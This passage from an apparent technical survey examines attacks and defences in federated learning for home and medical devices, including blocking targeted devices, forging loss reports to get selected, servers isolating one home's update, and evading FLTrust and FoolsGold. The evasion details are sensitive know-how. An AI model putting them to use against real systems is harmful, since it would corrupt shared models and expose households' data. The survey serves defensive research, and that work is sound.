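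| Digits | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% | 82% |
| Clothing | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| Text (DBPedia) | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

Blocking five random devices left accuracy on the text class at 54%, so the damage came from choosing the right five. Accuracy over all classes fell by only about one percentage point on average, which an operator could easily overlook. The attack did little harm on digits because the attacker misidentified most of the devices. When the attacker knew all 15 from the start and blocked them throughout, accuracy on the target class fell to zero on all three datasets.

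In the running example of 1,000 devices, the attacker would have to wait longer. Each device in the 60-device tests took part about five times in 30 rounds, while a home device would need about 100 rounds to take part that often. Each round also mixes 50 devices rather than 10. However, a rare class could be easier to trace. If only ten homes have examples of it, about 60% of rounds include none of those homes, so the rounds that improve the model on that class stand out.

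### Partial views and added poisoning

An internet provider sees only its own customers, and someone jamming Wi-Fi reaches only nearby homes. Severi and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who could observe only a fixed group of 20 of the 60 devices in the clothing test. The attacker blocked up to ten devices, and accuracy on the target class fell by about 44% relative to its normal level. The method of choosing the visible group could favour devices with the target class, so the attack might have been less effective with a random third of the network. But the people an attacker wants to affect may live close together. Severi and colleagues give the example of a government that controls a network and wants a keyboard model to handle a minority language badly.

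An attacker can also combine blocking with malicious devices that train on mislabelled examples of the target class and send enlarged updates. Without norm clipping, these poisoned updates did more damage than blocking, even when the attacker knew exactly which devices to block. With clipping, the damage from the two attacks was closer. In a digits test with clipping and unencrypted traffic, accuracy on the target class was 80% without an attack. It fell to 59% when the attacker blocked seven devices, 66% when the attacker used seven malicious devices, and 40% when the attacker did both.

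Blocking devices seems to matter most early in training, because a model can't start learning a class until it has seen examples of it.

### Inviting useful devices more often

The server can use the same score for defence. In UpSampling, a method from Severi and colleagues, the server finds the devices that most improve the model on a class it wants to protect and doubles their chance of an invitation, which lowers the other devices' chances. If the server does this for 15 of 60 devices, they fill half the places in an average round instead of a quarter.

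The server can test each device's update separately, while an attacker who sees only encrypted traffic can tell only how the whole round changed the model. The server can therefore find useful devices that the attacker missed.

The tests of the defence ran for 300 rounds on clothing and text, so their figures differ from those in the table above. The attacker blocked five devices in these two tests and ten in the digits test, and the combined attack added the same number of malicious devices:

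| Dataset | No attack, random selection | Blocking | Blocking, with UpSampling | Blocking and poisoning, with clipping | Blocking and poisoning, with clipping and UpSampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 80% | 76% | 89% | 44% | 71% |
| Clothing | 47% | 39% | 71% | 36% | 69% |
| Text (DBPedia) | 54% | 12% | 84% | 0% | 79% |

UpSampling needs clipping to work against the combined attack. Without it, accuracy on the target class was between 1% and 17%.

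The defended model often did better than the unattacked model, because UpSampling gives the class extra weight whether or not there is an attack. Severi and colleagues did not report results for UpSampling without an attack, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from protection and how much from the extra weight.

If secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server has to score devices from whole rounds instead. Under the combined attack, this reduced accuracy from 71% to 63% on digits and from 79% to 77% on text.

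The defence also requires the operator to decide which class to protect and to have labelled examples of it. That is easy for parcels but not for slang in a language that nobody at the company speaks. If the attacker blocks every device that holds examples of the class, inviting those devices more often does not help. Severi and colleagues suggest that the server could then recruit new devices with similar data.

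### Selecting devices by speed and loss

Most selection methods are designed to speed up training rather than to resist attacks. *FedCS* picks devices that can finish within a time limit. *Enhancing Federated Learning Privacy with QUBO* (2025) explains that power-of-choice collects the training loss from a random group of devices and picks those with the highest. The idea is that the model can learn more from a device whose data it still gets wrong.

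Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Oort*, combined speed and loss in one score:

$$U_i = n_i \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell_j^2} \;\times\; \begin{cases} (T/t_i)^{\alpha} & \text{if } t_i > T, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples on device $i$, $\ell_j$ is the loss on example $j$, $t_i$ is the time the device takes, and $T$ is the server's target length for a round. Lai and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$. A camera with 400 pictures and a typical loss of 0.5 scores 200. If it takes $3T$, its score drops to about 22.

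A device's score is unknown until it has taken part, so Oort reserves a share of places for untried devices, starting at 90% and falling to about 20%. It also raises the score of devices it has not picked for a long time.

Lai and colleagues tested Oort in a simulation of 14,477 devices that held photographs. One model took 36.3 hours to reach the target accuracy with random selection and 5.8 hours with Oort, and its final accuracy rose from 57.3% to 64.2%. The gains were much smaller on a speech task with 2,618 devices, where Oort was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as random selection. A network of 1,000 homes might therefore gain little.

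### How a device can get itself chosen

The server can measure how long a device takes, but it usually has to trust the loss the device reports. A camera that reports a loss of 5 instead of 0.5 multiplies its Oort score by ten. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that selection creates a new weakness, because malicious devices can change their behaviour or data to improve their chances of being selected.

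Lai and colleagues foresaw false reports and added two safeguards. Oort caps every score, for example at the 95th percentile, and it stops favouring a device after picking it more than ten times. Neither safeguard works well in the running example. The 100 malicious devices make up 10% of the network, so if they all report huge losses, the 95th-percentile score itself comes from a false report. Once only 20% of places go to untried devices, the malicious devices could take up to 40 of the 50 places in each round, and keep them for about 25 rounds before the ten-turn limit removed them. The same limit would then start to remove honest devices, since 1,000 devices with ten turns each can fill only 200 rounds of 50.

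Nobody seems to have tested this exact attack, but tests with bad data have had mixed results. Lai and colleagues gave some devices random wrong labels, which raised their losses, and Oort still outperformed random selection at every level of corruption they tried. Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao (2026), in *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding*, simulated a smaller network of 30 devices, six of which had very noisy pictures, and used only the loss part of Oort's score. The server kept choosing the noisy devices, which reduced accuracy. The result from 30 devices is probably a better guide to a small home network, because a few bad devices are less likely to dominate among thousands.

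To exclude noisy devices, Wilhelm and colleagues run a trial round before training. Each device calculates a score from the size of its gradients, and the server keeps only devices whose score is at least half the highest. This removed the noisy devices and improved accuracy. However, they tested only accidental noise, not devices that deliberately report false scores. A malicious device could report an enormous score, and every honest device would then fall below the threshold.

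*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) tested selection under a real attack, but with only 11 honest devices and one attacker, which sent random noise. The server shortlisted devices with a good record and then chose those with the highest loss. The attacker's reputation settled at around 0.05, while honest devices stayed at 0.85 or higher, and successful attacks became rarer as training went on. Random noise is easy to recognise, though, so the result is weak evidence of how selection would handle attackers who imitate honest devices.

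An attacker can send good updates early on to earn a good record, then send bad ones once the server chooses it often. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) counters this by using both a device's whole record and its last ten rounds, and a device is likely to be chosen only if both are good. In the early rounds the server has almost no information about any device, so it chooses nearly at random, and training takes longer to converge.

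Attackers can also forge measurements of connection quality. In *Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning Revisited*, Lyu and Li studied wireless systems in which the server selects devices by the measured state of their radio channel. Their attack, AirTrojan, forges those measurements, either to get a malicious device chosen or to keep an honest one out. When the server selected by channel quality and the measurements were not forged, a stealthy poisoning attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, because the malicious device was rarely chosen. Forging the measurements raised the success rate to about that of an attack with a guaranteed place in every round.

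A server that reaches homes over the internet normally has upload times rather than radio measurements, so this attack would need adapting. An attacker may not need to forge anything, because a malicious device on a fast line would rank well on any measure of speed. If the server considered only the 300 fastest homes and all 100 malicious devices were among them, the malicious share of the candidates would rise from 10% to 33%.

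### How a server can isolate one home

Secure aggregation protects a household only if enough of the other participants in the round are honest. Suppose the attacker runs the server as well as the 100 malicious devices, and invites one honest home and 49 malicious devices to a round. The attacker knows the updates those 49 devices sent, so it can subtract them from the sum and recover the honest home's update.

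*Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) calls this a biased selection attack. The server follows the training protocol in every other respect, so an invited household would see nothing unusual. Large networks are vulnerable too. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that if 1% of 100,000 devices collude with the server, those 1,000 devices are more than enough to fill a round of a few hundred.

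Some systems run the server's code in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The owner can't read the updates but still controls the network connection and the stored data. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these are enough to manipulate which devices take part. If the system doesn't require a minimum number of updates, the owner can hold back every update except one, and the new model then reveals that home's update.

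The owner can also restore the environment to an earlier state and rerun the same round with different devices left out. Comparing the results shows what the missing devices contributed. With Krum, each run reveals one device's update, and the owner can then leave that update out and rerun the round to get another.

The same method can damage the model much as Severi and colleagues' attack does. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, 30 of 100 devices had pictures of trucks. When the server excluded 25 of those devices, the model became poor at recognising trucks. The owner would not need to know in advance which devices had truck pictures, because repeated runs with different exclusions would gradually reveal them.

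Wu and colleagues address this by using several servers, each with its own trusted hardware. The servers keep a shared record that nobody can rewind, and the lead server combines updates only after enough of the others have reported which ones they received. Wu and colleagues tested the system with up to 3,400 simulated devices on 50 cloud machines. For a home-device company, the main difficulty may be finding independent operators, since servers all owned by one company could collude.

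### Letting devices draw lots

Lotto takes the choice away from the server. Each device has a secret key, which it uses with the round number to calculate a number $\beta_i$ between 0 and $m$. The result looks random, and the device can't choose it. The calculation also produces a proof, so other devices can check the number without learning the key. A device may take part if

$$\beta_i < \frac{\alpha s m}{n},$$

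where $s$ is the number of places, $n$ is the number of devices in the draw and $\alpha = 1.3$ provides some spare candidates. In the running example, each device has a 6.5% chance, so about 65 qualify for 50 places. The server picks 50 of them at random and sends everyone the list with the proofs. Each device checks the proofs, confirms that the list has the right length and compares signatures with the others to make sure they all received the same list. If a check fails, it withdraws.

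A malicious server can still skew the selection slightly when it reduces 65 candidates to 50. If it removes only honest devices, the expected malicious share rises from 10% to 13%. The chance that malicious devices fill half the places is about four in a billion per round, whereas a server free to choose the devices could make this happen every round.

The server could also claim that the network is smaller than it is, which would make more devices qualify and give it more honest ones to remove, so each device refuses to take part if $n$ is below a minimum. This is a problem for homes, where many devices are often unavailable. If only 500 of the 1,000 devices are available, the server has to use $n = 500$ to fill its rounds. If all 100 malicious devices are among them, their expected share of a round can reach 26%, and the chance that they fill half the places rises to about 1 in 1,200 per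 round. Over 1,000 rounds, that would probably happen at least once. A smaller round or a higher minimum would help, but training would be slower or cancelled.

Lotto can also approximate methods such as Oort. The server excludes a limited share of the slowest or least useful devices, and the rest draw lots. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 700 emulated devices and 70 places per round. Excluding devices in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality matched Oort's training speed on one task and was about 1.1 times faster on two others. Training was 1.6 to 3 times as fast as with random selection. The method works best when most devices are good and a few are very slow, as in this test.

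The exclusions let a malicious server remove some honest homes. If it removes 200 of them from the running example, the malicious share rises from 10% to 12.5% before the draw. Jiang and colleagues calculate that with 5% malicious devices, the server could exclude up to 75% of the network before the malicious share reached 20%.

Lotto lengthened rounds by less than about 10% and increased network traffic by less than 1%. The work on each participating device took up to about 40% longer, but most of the extra work happened while other devices were also working. Lotto needs a trusted register of devices and their keys, and it does not stop an attacker from registering fake devices. It only keeps malicious devices' share of a round close to their share of the register.

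### Homes that the server picks too often or too rarely

Favouring fast, well-connected homes can leave others out of the model. Lai and colleagues tested a version of Oort that penalised slow devices by the same standard throughout training. Its final accuracy was 2.4 to 3.1 points lower than that of the normal version, which relaxes its time limit as training goes on. Slow devices had useful data that the model never learned from. This fits with Huba and colleagues' finding that slow devices often have the most data.

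Oort also distributes the work much less evenly than random selection. Lai and colleagues found that the variance in how many rounds each device joined was 0.39 with random selection and 6.52 with Oort. Oort has a setting that gives some weight to fairness. At the halfway setting, the variance was 2.03 and training took 13.1 hours, compared with 36.3 hours for random selection, but final accuracy fell from 64.2% to 59.7%.

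Inviting a home more often also increases its privacy risk. In the running example, random selection collects about 50 updates from each home over 1,000 rounds. If UpSampling doubles a home's chances, that rises to about 100, and an attacker who needs ten updates from the same device could get them in about 100 rounds instead of 200. UpSampling adds this risk for homes with scarce data, which may have the most private information to protect.

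An attacker on the network path could even count how often each home is invited, find the homes that the server ranks highest, and block them. Severi and colleagues' attacker did not try this. The reported losses also reveal something about a household, though Lai and colleagues found that Oort still trained faster than random selection with a lot of random noise added to the scores.

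## Weighting updates by trust

Instead of dropping suspicious updates, a server can give every update a trust score and use it as the update's weight in the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k \in R_t} s_k \, \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in R_t} s_k}.$$

Federated averaging sets $s_k$ to the number of examples the device reports. A trust method can base $s_k$ on how the device's update compares with one the server computes from its own clean data, how it compares with the other devices' updates, or how the device behaved in earlier rounds.

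### Comparing each update with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a root dataset of about 100 correctly labelled examples that no attacker has touched. The server then does the following in every round:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset in the same way as the devices do. The result is a reference update, $\Delta_0$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each device's update and the reference. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
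3. It replaces negative similarities with zero. The result is the trust score.
4. It stretches or shrinks each update to the length of the reference.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

In symbols, the score and the combined update are

$$s_k = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0 \rangle}{\|\Delta_k\| \, \|\Delta_0\|}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_k s_k \, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|} \, \Delta_k.$$

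Suppose the model has two weights and the reference is (1, 0). Devices A and B are honest, and C sends a large reversed update:

| Device | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| C | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The plain average is (−2.8, 0.43), which moves the model backwards. FLTrust gives (0.71, 0), which moves it in the direction of the reference.

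If C kept its score of −1 instead of having it replaced with zero, the negative weight would reverse its update, and the scores would add up to only 0.4. The combined update would be (5, 0), five times as long as the reference. When Cao and colleagues left negative scores in place, the error rate on handwritten digits rose from 5% to 28% without any attack. When they left out the rescaling instead, an attack with enlarged updates raised the error rate to 94%.

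FLTrust ignores example counts, so a device cannot gain weight by claiming 18,000 examples. The formula is undefined when every trust score is zero. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which uses FLTrust on the final part of an image classifier, has the server apply the reference update itself in that case. This is most likely in a round with few devices.

### Tests of FLTrust

Cao and colleagues simulated 100 devices in most tests, 20% of them malicious. Half of the examples of each class went to one group of devices and the rest were spread over the others. The phone-sensor data came from 30 real users, and the tissue images went to 40 devices. These are the accuracies without an attack and under the most damaging of four untargeted attacks, one of which Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust:

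| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Median, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96% | 95% | 94% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84% | 82% | 80% | 18% |
| Phone sensors | 97% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Tissue images | 90% | 90% | 87% | 53% |

A backdoor attack against FLTrust succeeded at most 3% of the time. FLTrust also did best on uneven data in the independent benchmark of 17 defences described earlier.

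FLTrust does not need an honest majority. Against an attack designed to defeat it, accuracy stayed close to the unattacked level with 40% to 60% of devices malicious, depending on the dataset. This is useful in home networks, because the method can still work in a round where few devices report and half of them are malicious.

Cao and colleagues also prove that the error stays bounded for any number of malicious devices. The proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the root dataset and every device's data come from the same distribution. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of weights to root examples. With 100 examples and 1.4 million weights, the bound is probably too loose to be useful in practice, so the evidence for FLTrust comes from the experiments.

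### What the clean data must contain

The root dataset can be small, but it has to resemble the devices' data. Cao and colleagues tested root datasets in which one class was overrepresented. The table gives FLTrust's accuracy under the attack designed against it:

| Dataset | Representative | 40% from one class | 60% from one class | 80% from one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | 92% | 87% | 10% |
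| Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 84% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 73% | 32% | 10% |
| Phone sensors | 95% | 94% | 91% | 52% |

On CIFAR-10, training failed at 80% even without an attack.

Some operators can collect suitable data cheaply. According to Cao and colleagues, Google had employees type with Gboard to create clean data for its next-word model. A camera company could ask its staff to film their front doors, and 100 labelled pictures would cost little. But if none of the staff has a dog, the reference update contains almost nothing about dogs. An update from a home whose pictures mostly show dogs could then be nearly perpendicular to the reference update and get hardly any weight. An operator can fix this for classes it knows about, but not for a dialect or a type of house that nobody thought to include.

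Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset, or if the operator collects it from the internet.

### Attacks that match the reference

An attacker does not have to reverse its update. Suppose a malicious update is at an angle $\theta$ to the reference. Its score is $\cos\theta$, and after rescaling, the part that pushes the model sideways has length $\sin\theta$ (taking the reference's length as 1). The weighted sideways push is therefore roughly

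$$\cos\theta \, \sin\theta,$$

which is largest at 45 degrees, where the score is 0.71. Honest updates may well score lower than that, because each home's data differs from the root dataset and both updates are noisy.

In a round with only five honest updates that score 0.3 each, five malicious updates that score 0.1 each get a quarter of the total weight. If the attacker raises the malicious updates' scores to 0.5 each, their share rises to 63%.

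Two later attacks exploit this. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) presents Faker, which multiplies the entries of an honest model by different factors, chosen to do as much damage as possible while keeping the score high enough for FLTrust to accept the result. The entries can change a lot while the similarity stays high. Multiplying the entries of (1, 1) by 0.1 and 1.9 almost erases the first entry, but the result, (0.1, 1.9), still has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the original.

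The second attack modifies existing poisoning methods to evade detection. The original methods often produced updates more than 90 degrees from the reference, which FLTrust ignores. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) found that the modified methods produced updates about as close to the reference as honest ones, or closer. FLTrust then gave some of these malicious updates more weight than honest ones.

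These results weaken the case for using FLTrust against attackers who know about it. Cao and colleagues had noted that stronger attacks than their own might exist. The method still limits the length of every update and removes reversed ones, so it remains a reasonable defence against faulty devices and simple attacks.

A more recent response, *EnCAgg*, replaces the clean data with the known honest devices described earlier, and requires at least two of them. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates differ most, and groups updates that lie close together. It uses the distance between the updates of two known honest devices to set how close is required. A second model then generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group, which help to reconnect honest outliers that the first grouping left out.

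In the running example, the server would have to invite its known devices deliberately. With five known devices among 1,000, random selection would include at least one of them in only about 23% of rounds. The known devices would also need reliable connections, because the method loses its reference if they drop out.

### Penalising updates that look too similar

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, start from the opposite idea, that too much agreement is suspicious. An attacker who runs many fake devices gives them all the same goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest updates do. Their method, FoolsGold, needs no clean data and no estimate of the number of attackers:

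1. For each device, the server adds up all the updates it has ever sent.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals, using only weights in the model's output layer that matter for its predictions.
3. It notes each device's highest similarity to any other device, $v_i$.
4. If device $i$ resembles device $j$, but $j$ has a higher maximum, the server multiplies their similarity by $v_i / v_j$ when it scores device $i$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. It protects an honest device that happens to resemble an attacker.
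5. The device's weight is one minus its highest remaining similarity. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes high weights towards 1 and low weights towards 0.

Suppose two fake devices have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest home has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to them. Pardoning reduces the home's highest similarity from 0.3 to $0.3 \times 0.3 / 0.95 = 0.09$. The last adjustments then raise the home's weight from 0.91 to 1 and lower each fake device's weight from 0.05 to 0.

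In their main digits test, Fung and colleagues used ten honest devices, each with pictures of a single digit, and malicious devices that labelled 1s as 7s. With plain averaging, two malicious devices made the model read 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even when 990 fake devices faced the ten honest ones. The researchers also ran tests with ten honest devices and five fake ones, varying how much data the devices had in common, from one class each to an even mix of all classes. In these tests, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time on digits and faces.

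FoolsGold performed worst against a single malicious device because it detects attackers by the similarity between their updates. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum, set to remove one update.

The method can also penalise honest homes. In the standard version, the last adjustment is $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\alpha$ is the rescaled weight. If the most distinctive device in the round resembles no other, any device with a similarity above about 0.62 gets no weight. Two doorbell cameras filming the same street from opposite sides could easily exceed that, and so could energy meters in identical flats. Pardoning would not help them, because it only applies when one device has a higher maximum similarity than the other.

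Fung and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in a test on network-intrusion data, where FoolsGold penalised an honest device for supposedly colluding with the attacker. Their tests with an even mix of data, however, suggest that random differences between training batches keep honest updates distinct. But most of their tests compared only the current updates, not the totals over many rounds. Adding up the rounds averages out the random differences, so homes with similar data could look more alike as training goes on.

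An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can have two fake devices add a random vector to one update and subtract it from the other, so that the updates look different but their sum stays the same. This worked when the server compared all the model's weights but failed when it compared only the most important 10%. Fake devices can also track how similar their updates are to each other and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is low. In one test of this second attack, the attacker needed at least ten fake devices for every honest device with opposing data. That is a high ratio, but the 100 malicious devices in the running example could still reach it for a class that only ten homes have.

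The uncoordinated attack by Mouri and colleagues might avoid detection without this effort. Reversing two honest updates does not change the angle between them, so the malicious updates would be no more similar to each other than honest ones are.

### Keeping a record of each device

A single round gives weak evidence about a device, so many systems combine evidence from several rounds into a reputation. How a system scores each round matters more than how it combines the scores, because a poor test can give attackers a good reputation. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) compared the final reputations of honest and malicious devices under several defences. When Multi-Krum was the test in each round, honest devices' reputations were about 0.68 higher on average than those of malicious devices, which were close to zero. Under another defence, AutoDFL, some malicious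 devices had reputations of up to about 0.85 when the data was uneven and the backdoor was subtle.

The server also has to be careful when combining the record with other weights. *FLARE* (2025) multiplies each device's reputation by its number of examples and clips long updates to the median length. If devices report their own example counts, a malicious device with a reputation of 0.1 could claim ten times as many examples as it has and recover its full weight despite the clipping.

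### Trust-weighted systems for medical and household devices

AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, designed TW-Fed for gateways that connect hospital sensors to the network. These are small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, comparable to a home hub, and they learn to recognise network attacks. Each gateway sends a sketch of its update, which compresses 119,812 numbers to 1,024. The server takes the median of the sketches, computes each sketch's cosine similarity $c$ to it and updates the gateway's trust score $\tau$:

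$$\tau \leftarrow 0.9\,\tau + 0.1\,\sigma\bigl(12\,(c - 0.10)\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. It maps a similarity of 0.4 to 0.97 and a similarity of −0.2 to 0.03.

AL-Mashakbah and colleagues emulated 20 gateways with uneven data, 16 of which took part in each round. Malicious gateways labelled attack traffic as harmless. These were the accuracies after 100 rounds:

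| Malicious share | Plain average | Krum | TW-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 82.1% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 86.0% | 93.4% |

With 30% of gateways malicious, a backdoor succeeded 91.5% of the time under plain averaging, 21.3% under Krum and 6.8% under TW-Fed. TW-Fed added 0.09 seconds per round on a Raspberry Pi.

The attacks were simple, though. Harmless traffic makes up 80% of the data, and gateways that flipped labels still trained correctly on all of it. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates the median, though they acknowledge that one could be a problem. By their formula, an update can point 66 degrees away from the median and still earn 97% of the full mark. They compared TW-Fed with Krum but not with FLTrust, FoolsGold or the median. To keep updates hidden, each gateway multiplies its own update by its trust score,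 but the server cannot check that it does.

*Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning for IoT intrusion detection* describes AGAT-FL, whose tests are weaker. AGAT-FL reached 94.0% accuracy on traffic from infected smart devices, compared with 89.2% for plain averaging, and its accuracy remained high until about 20% of the devices were malicious. But the tests mainly compared it with methods for handling differences in devices and data, not with robust aggregation rules, and they ran on a machine with a data-centre graphics card.

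AGAT-FL's trust score also has a design problem. After each round, the server multiplies it by

$$\exp\bigl(-\lambda \, \|\Delta_k - \bar\Delta\|^2\bigr),$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of the updates it received and $\lambda$ sets how fast trust falls. This factor is never above 1, so by this rule a device cannot regain lost trust. Suppose an honest camera on an unusual street keeps 98% of its score each time, and a typical camera keeps 99.5%. After 50 updates, the unusual camera has a score of 0.36 and the typical one 0.78. A malicious device that has never reported still has its full score.

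These systems are hard to rank against each other because, as Raj P V and colleagues point out, researchers use different datasets, data splits, attacks and measures. FLTrust has the broadest tests of the methods described here, and other researchers have attacked it directly. TW-Fed has promising results but still needs tests against an adaptive attacker. AGAT-FL's results provide little evidence on whether its trust score is better than a median.

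### What missed rounds do to a record

A device's record helps the server only if the device reports often enough to build one. In TW-Fed's backdoor test, malicious gateways' trust scores typically fell below 0.15 within 12 to 18 rounds, during which each gateway sent about 10 to 14 updates. In the running example, the server invites each device once every 20 rounds, so that many updates would take about 200 to 300 rounds.

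A simple version of the decaying score shows how dropouts affect it. Every device starts at 0.5. After each invitation, the server computes

$$T \leftarrow 0.9\,T + 0.1\,x,$$

where $x$ is 1 for an update that passes the server's test and 0 for one that fails. Suppose the test is always right, a steady attacker fails every time, and an honest home misses every second round. The server can ignore missed rounds and leave the score unchanged, or it can count them as failures:

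| Device | After 10 invitations | After 20 invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady attacker | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Honest home, always present | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Honest home, misses half, server ignores absences | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Honest home, misses half, absences count as failures | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If the server ignores absences, the unreliable home only builds trust more slowly. If it counts them as failures, the home never gets much above half the weight of a reliable one, however good its updates are. Counting absences would also help an attacker on the network path, who could ruin a home's score by cutting off its connection. A missing update says almost nothing about honesty. (Late updates raise a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

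Even a perfect test does not stop the attacker described earlier, who earns a good record before poisoning updates. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) also raises this risk. After 20 good updates, a malicious device has a score of 0.94. If it then poisons every update, its score is still 0.50 after six attacks, slightly higher than that of the honest home whose absences count as failures. If it instead poisons one update in five, its score stays at about 0.8 indefinitely. The server could reduce scores faster after a failure, but honest homes with unusual data would then lose more from each false alarm.

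Some trust records have the side effect of penalising devices that miss rounds. *FL-Defender* (2022) adds up the similarity between each device's updates and the centre of all the updates, over every round the device joins. The server then subtracts the first quartile of these totals from every device's total and sets negative results to zero, so roughly the lowest quarter of devices get no weight. An honest device that has reported five times with a similarity of 0.9 has a total of 4.5, and would rank below a malicious device that has reported 20 times with a similarity of 0.3, which has a total of 6. Dividing each total by the number of reports would fix this.

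In FoolsGold, missing history instead makes fake devices harder to recognise as a group, because a total based on one or two updates is noisy. An attacker could exploit this by using each device only a few times.

FLTrust avoids these problems because it scores each update separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. A home that returns after a month gets the same treatment as one that never left, and an attacker gains nothing from earlier good behaviour. This is a strong reason to use FLTrust in a network with frequent dropouts, provided the operator can collect representative clean data.

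None of the tests of FLTrust, FoolsGold, TW-Fed or AGAT-FL described here used dropouts measured in home networks. In Cao and colleagues' tests, every device reported in every round. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues came closest to home conditions by simulating gateways that failed mid-round with a probability of up to 40%, while 30% of the gateways flipped labels. TW-Fed scored higher than plain averaging throughout, but every gateway in the simulation had the same chance of failing. In homes, the same households tend to drop out repeatedly, and their records suffer most.

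## Accepting updates that arrive late

A home with a slow uplink can finish its training and still contribute nothing, because the server closes the round before the update arrives. Asynchronous training avoids this waste by changing the model whenever an update comes in. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, write the rule as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g_i^{\,t-\tau_i},$$

where $g_i^{\,t-\tau_i}$ is the gradient that device $i$ computed from version $t - \tau_i$ of the model. The delay $\tau_i$ is the update's staleness. The server then sends the new version straight back to the device.

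Updates are more out of date when more devices train at once. If 50 devices are always training and the server changes the model after every update, each change makes the other 49 devices' copies one version older, so the average update is 49 versions old when it arrives. If the server collects ten updates before each change, the average falls to about five.

### Why a late update is hard to judge

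The median, the trimmed mean and Krum compare updates with each other, but a server that acts on each update as it arrives has only one at a time. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that comparing the last few arrivals does not help, because they could all come from one malicious device.

Fast devices can also gain influence. Suppose all 1,000 devices in the running example train continuously, and a malicious device takes 10 seconds to produce an update while an honest one takes 60. The 100 malicious devices then send ten updates per second and the 900 honest ones send 15, so 10% of the devices supply 40% of the updates. A server can prevent this by giving each free place to a randomly chosen device, which keeps the malicious devices' share of updates at 10%.

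Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* that no defence can withstand even a single attacker if honest devices can be delayed indefinitely and the server accepts any number of updates in a row from one device. The attacker can send updates faster than any other device, and the server will apply them.

Honest late updates can also look like attacks. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2/2$, so that the gradient equals $w$ and the best value is zero. A device downloads the model at $w = 2$ and computes a gradient of 2. By the time it reports, other updates have moved the weight to −0.5, where the correct gradient is −0.5. The honest update now has the wrong sign and is four times the correct size, much like an update that an attacker has reversed and enlarged. Damaskinos and colleagues write in their conference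 poster that "Asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behavior".

### Buffers and a median

One solution is to let the devices work without waiting but make the server wait. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) describes a method of this kind, called BASGD. The server sets up $B$ buffers and assigns every device to one of them, so a device that sends 100 updates in a row still affects only one buffer. Each buffer holds the average of the updates its devices have sent. When every buffer contains at least one update, the server takes the median of the buffer averages, changes the model and empties the buffers.

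Yang and Li recommend $2r + 1$ buffers to withstand $r$ malicious devices when a median combines the buffers. The running example would need 201 buffers, with about five devices each, so every change to the model would require updates from at least 201 homes. Using fewer buffers is risky because one malicious device can spoil a buffer's average. With 50 buffers of 20 devices each, about 44 would contain at least one malicious device.

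If a buffer stays empty for too long because its devices have stopped sending updates, the server discards everything it has collected and spreads the active devices evenly over the buffers. This handles a local outage, but it can't help if fewer than 201 devices are active.

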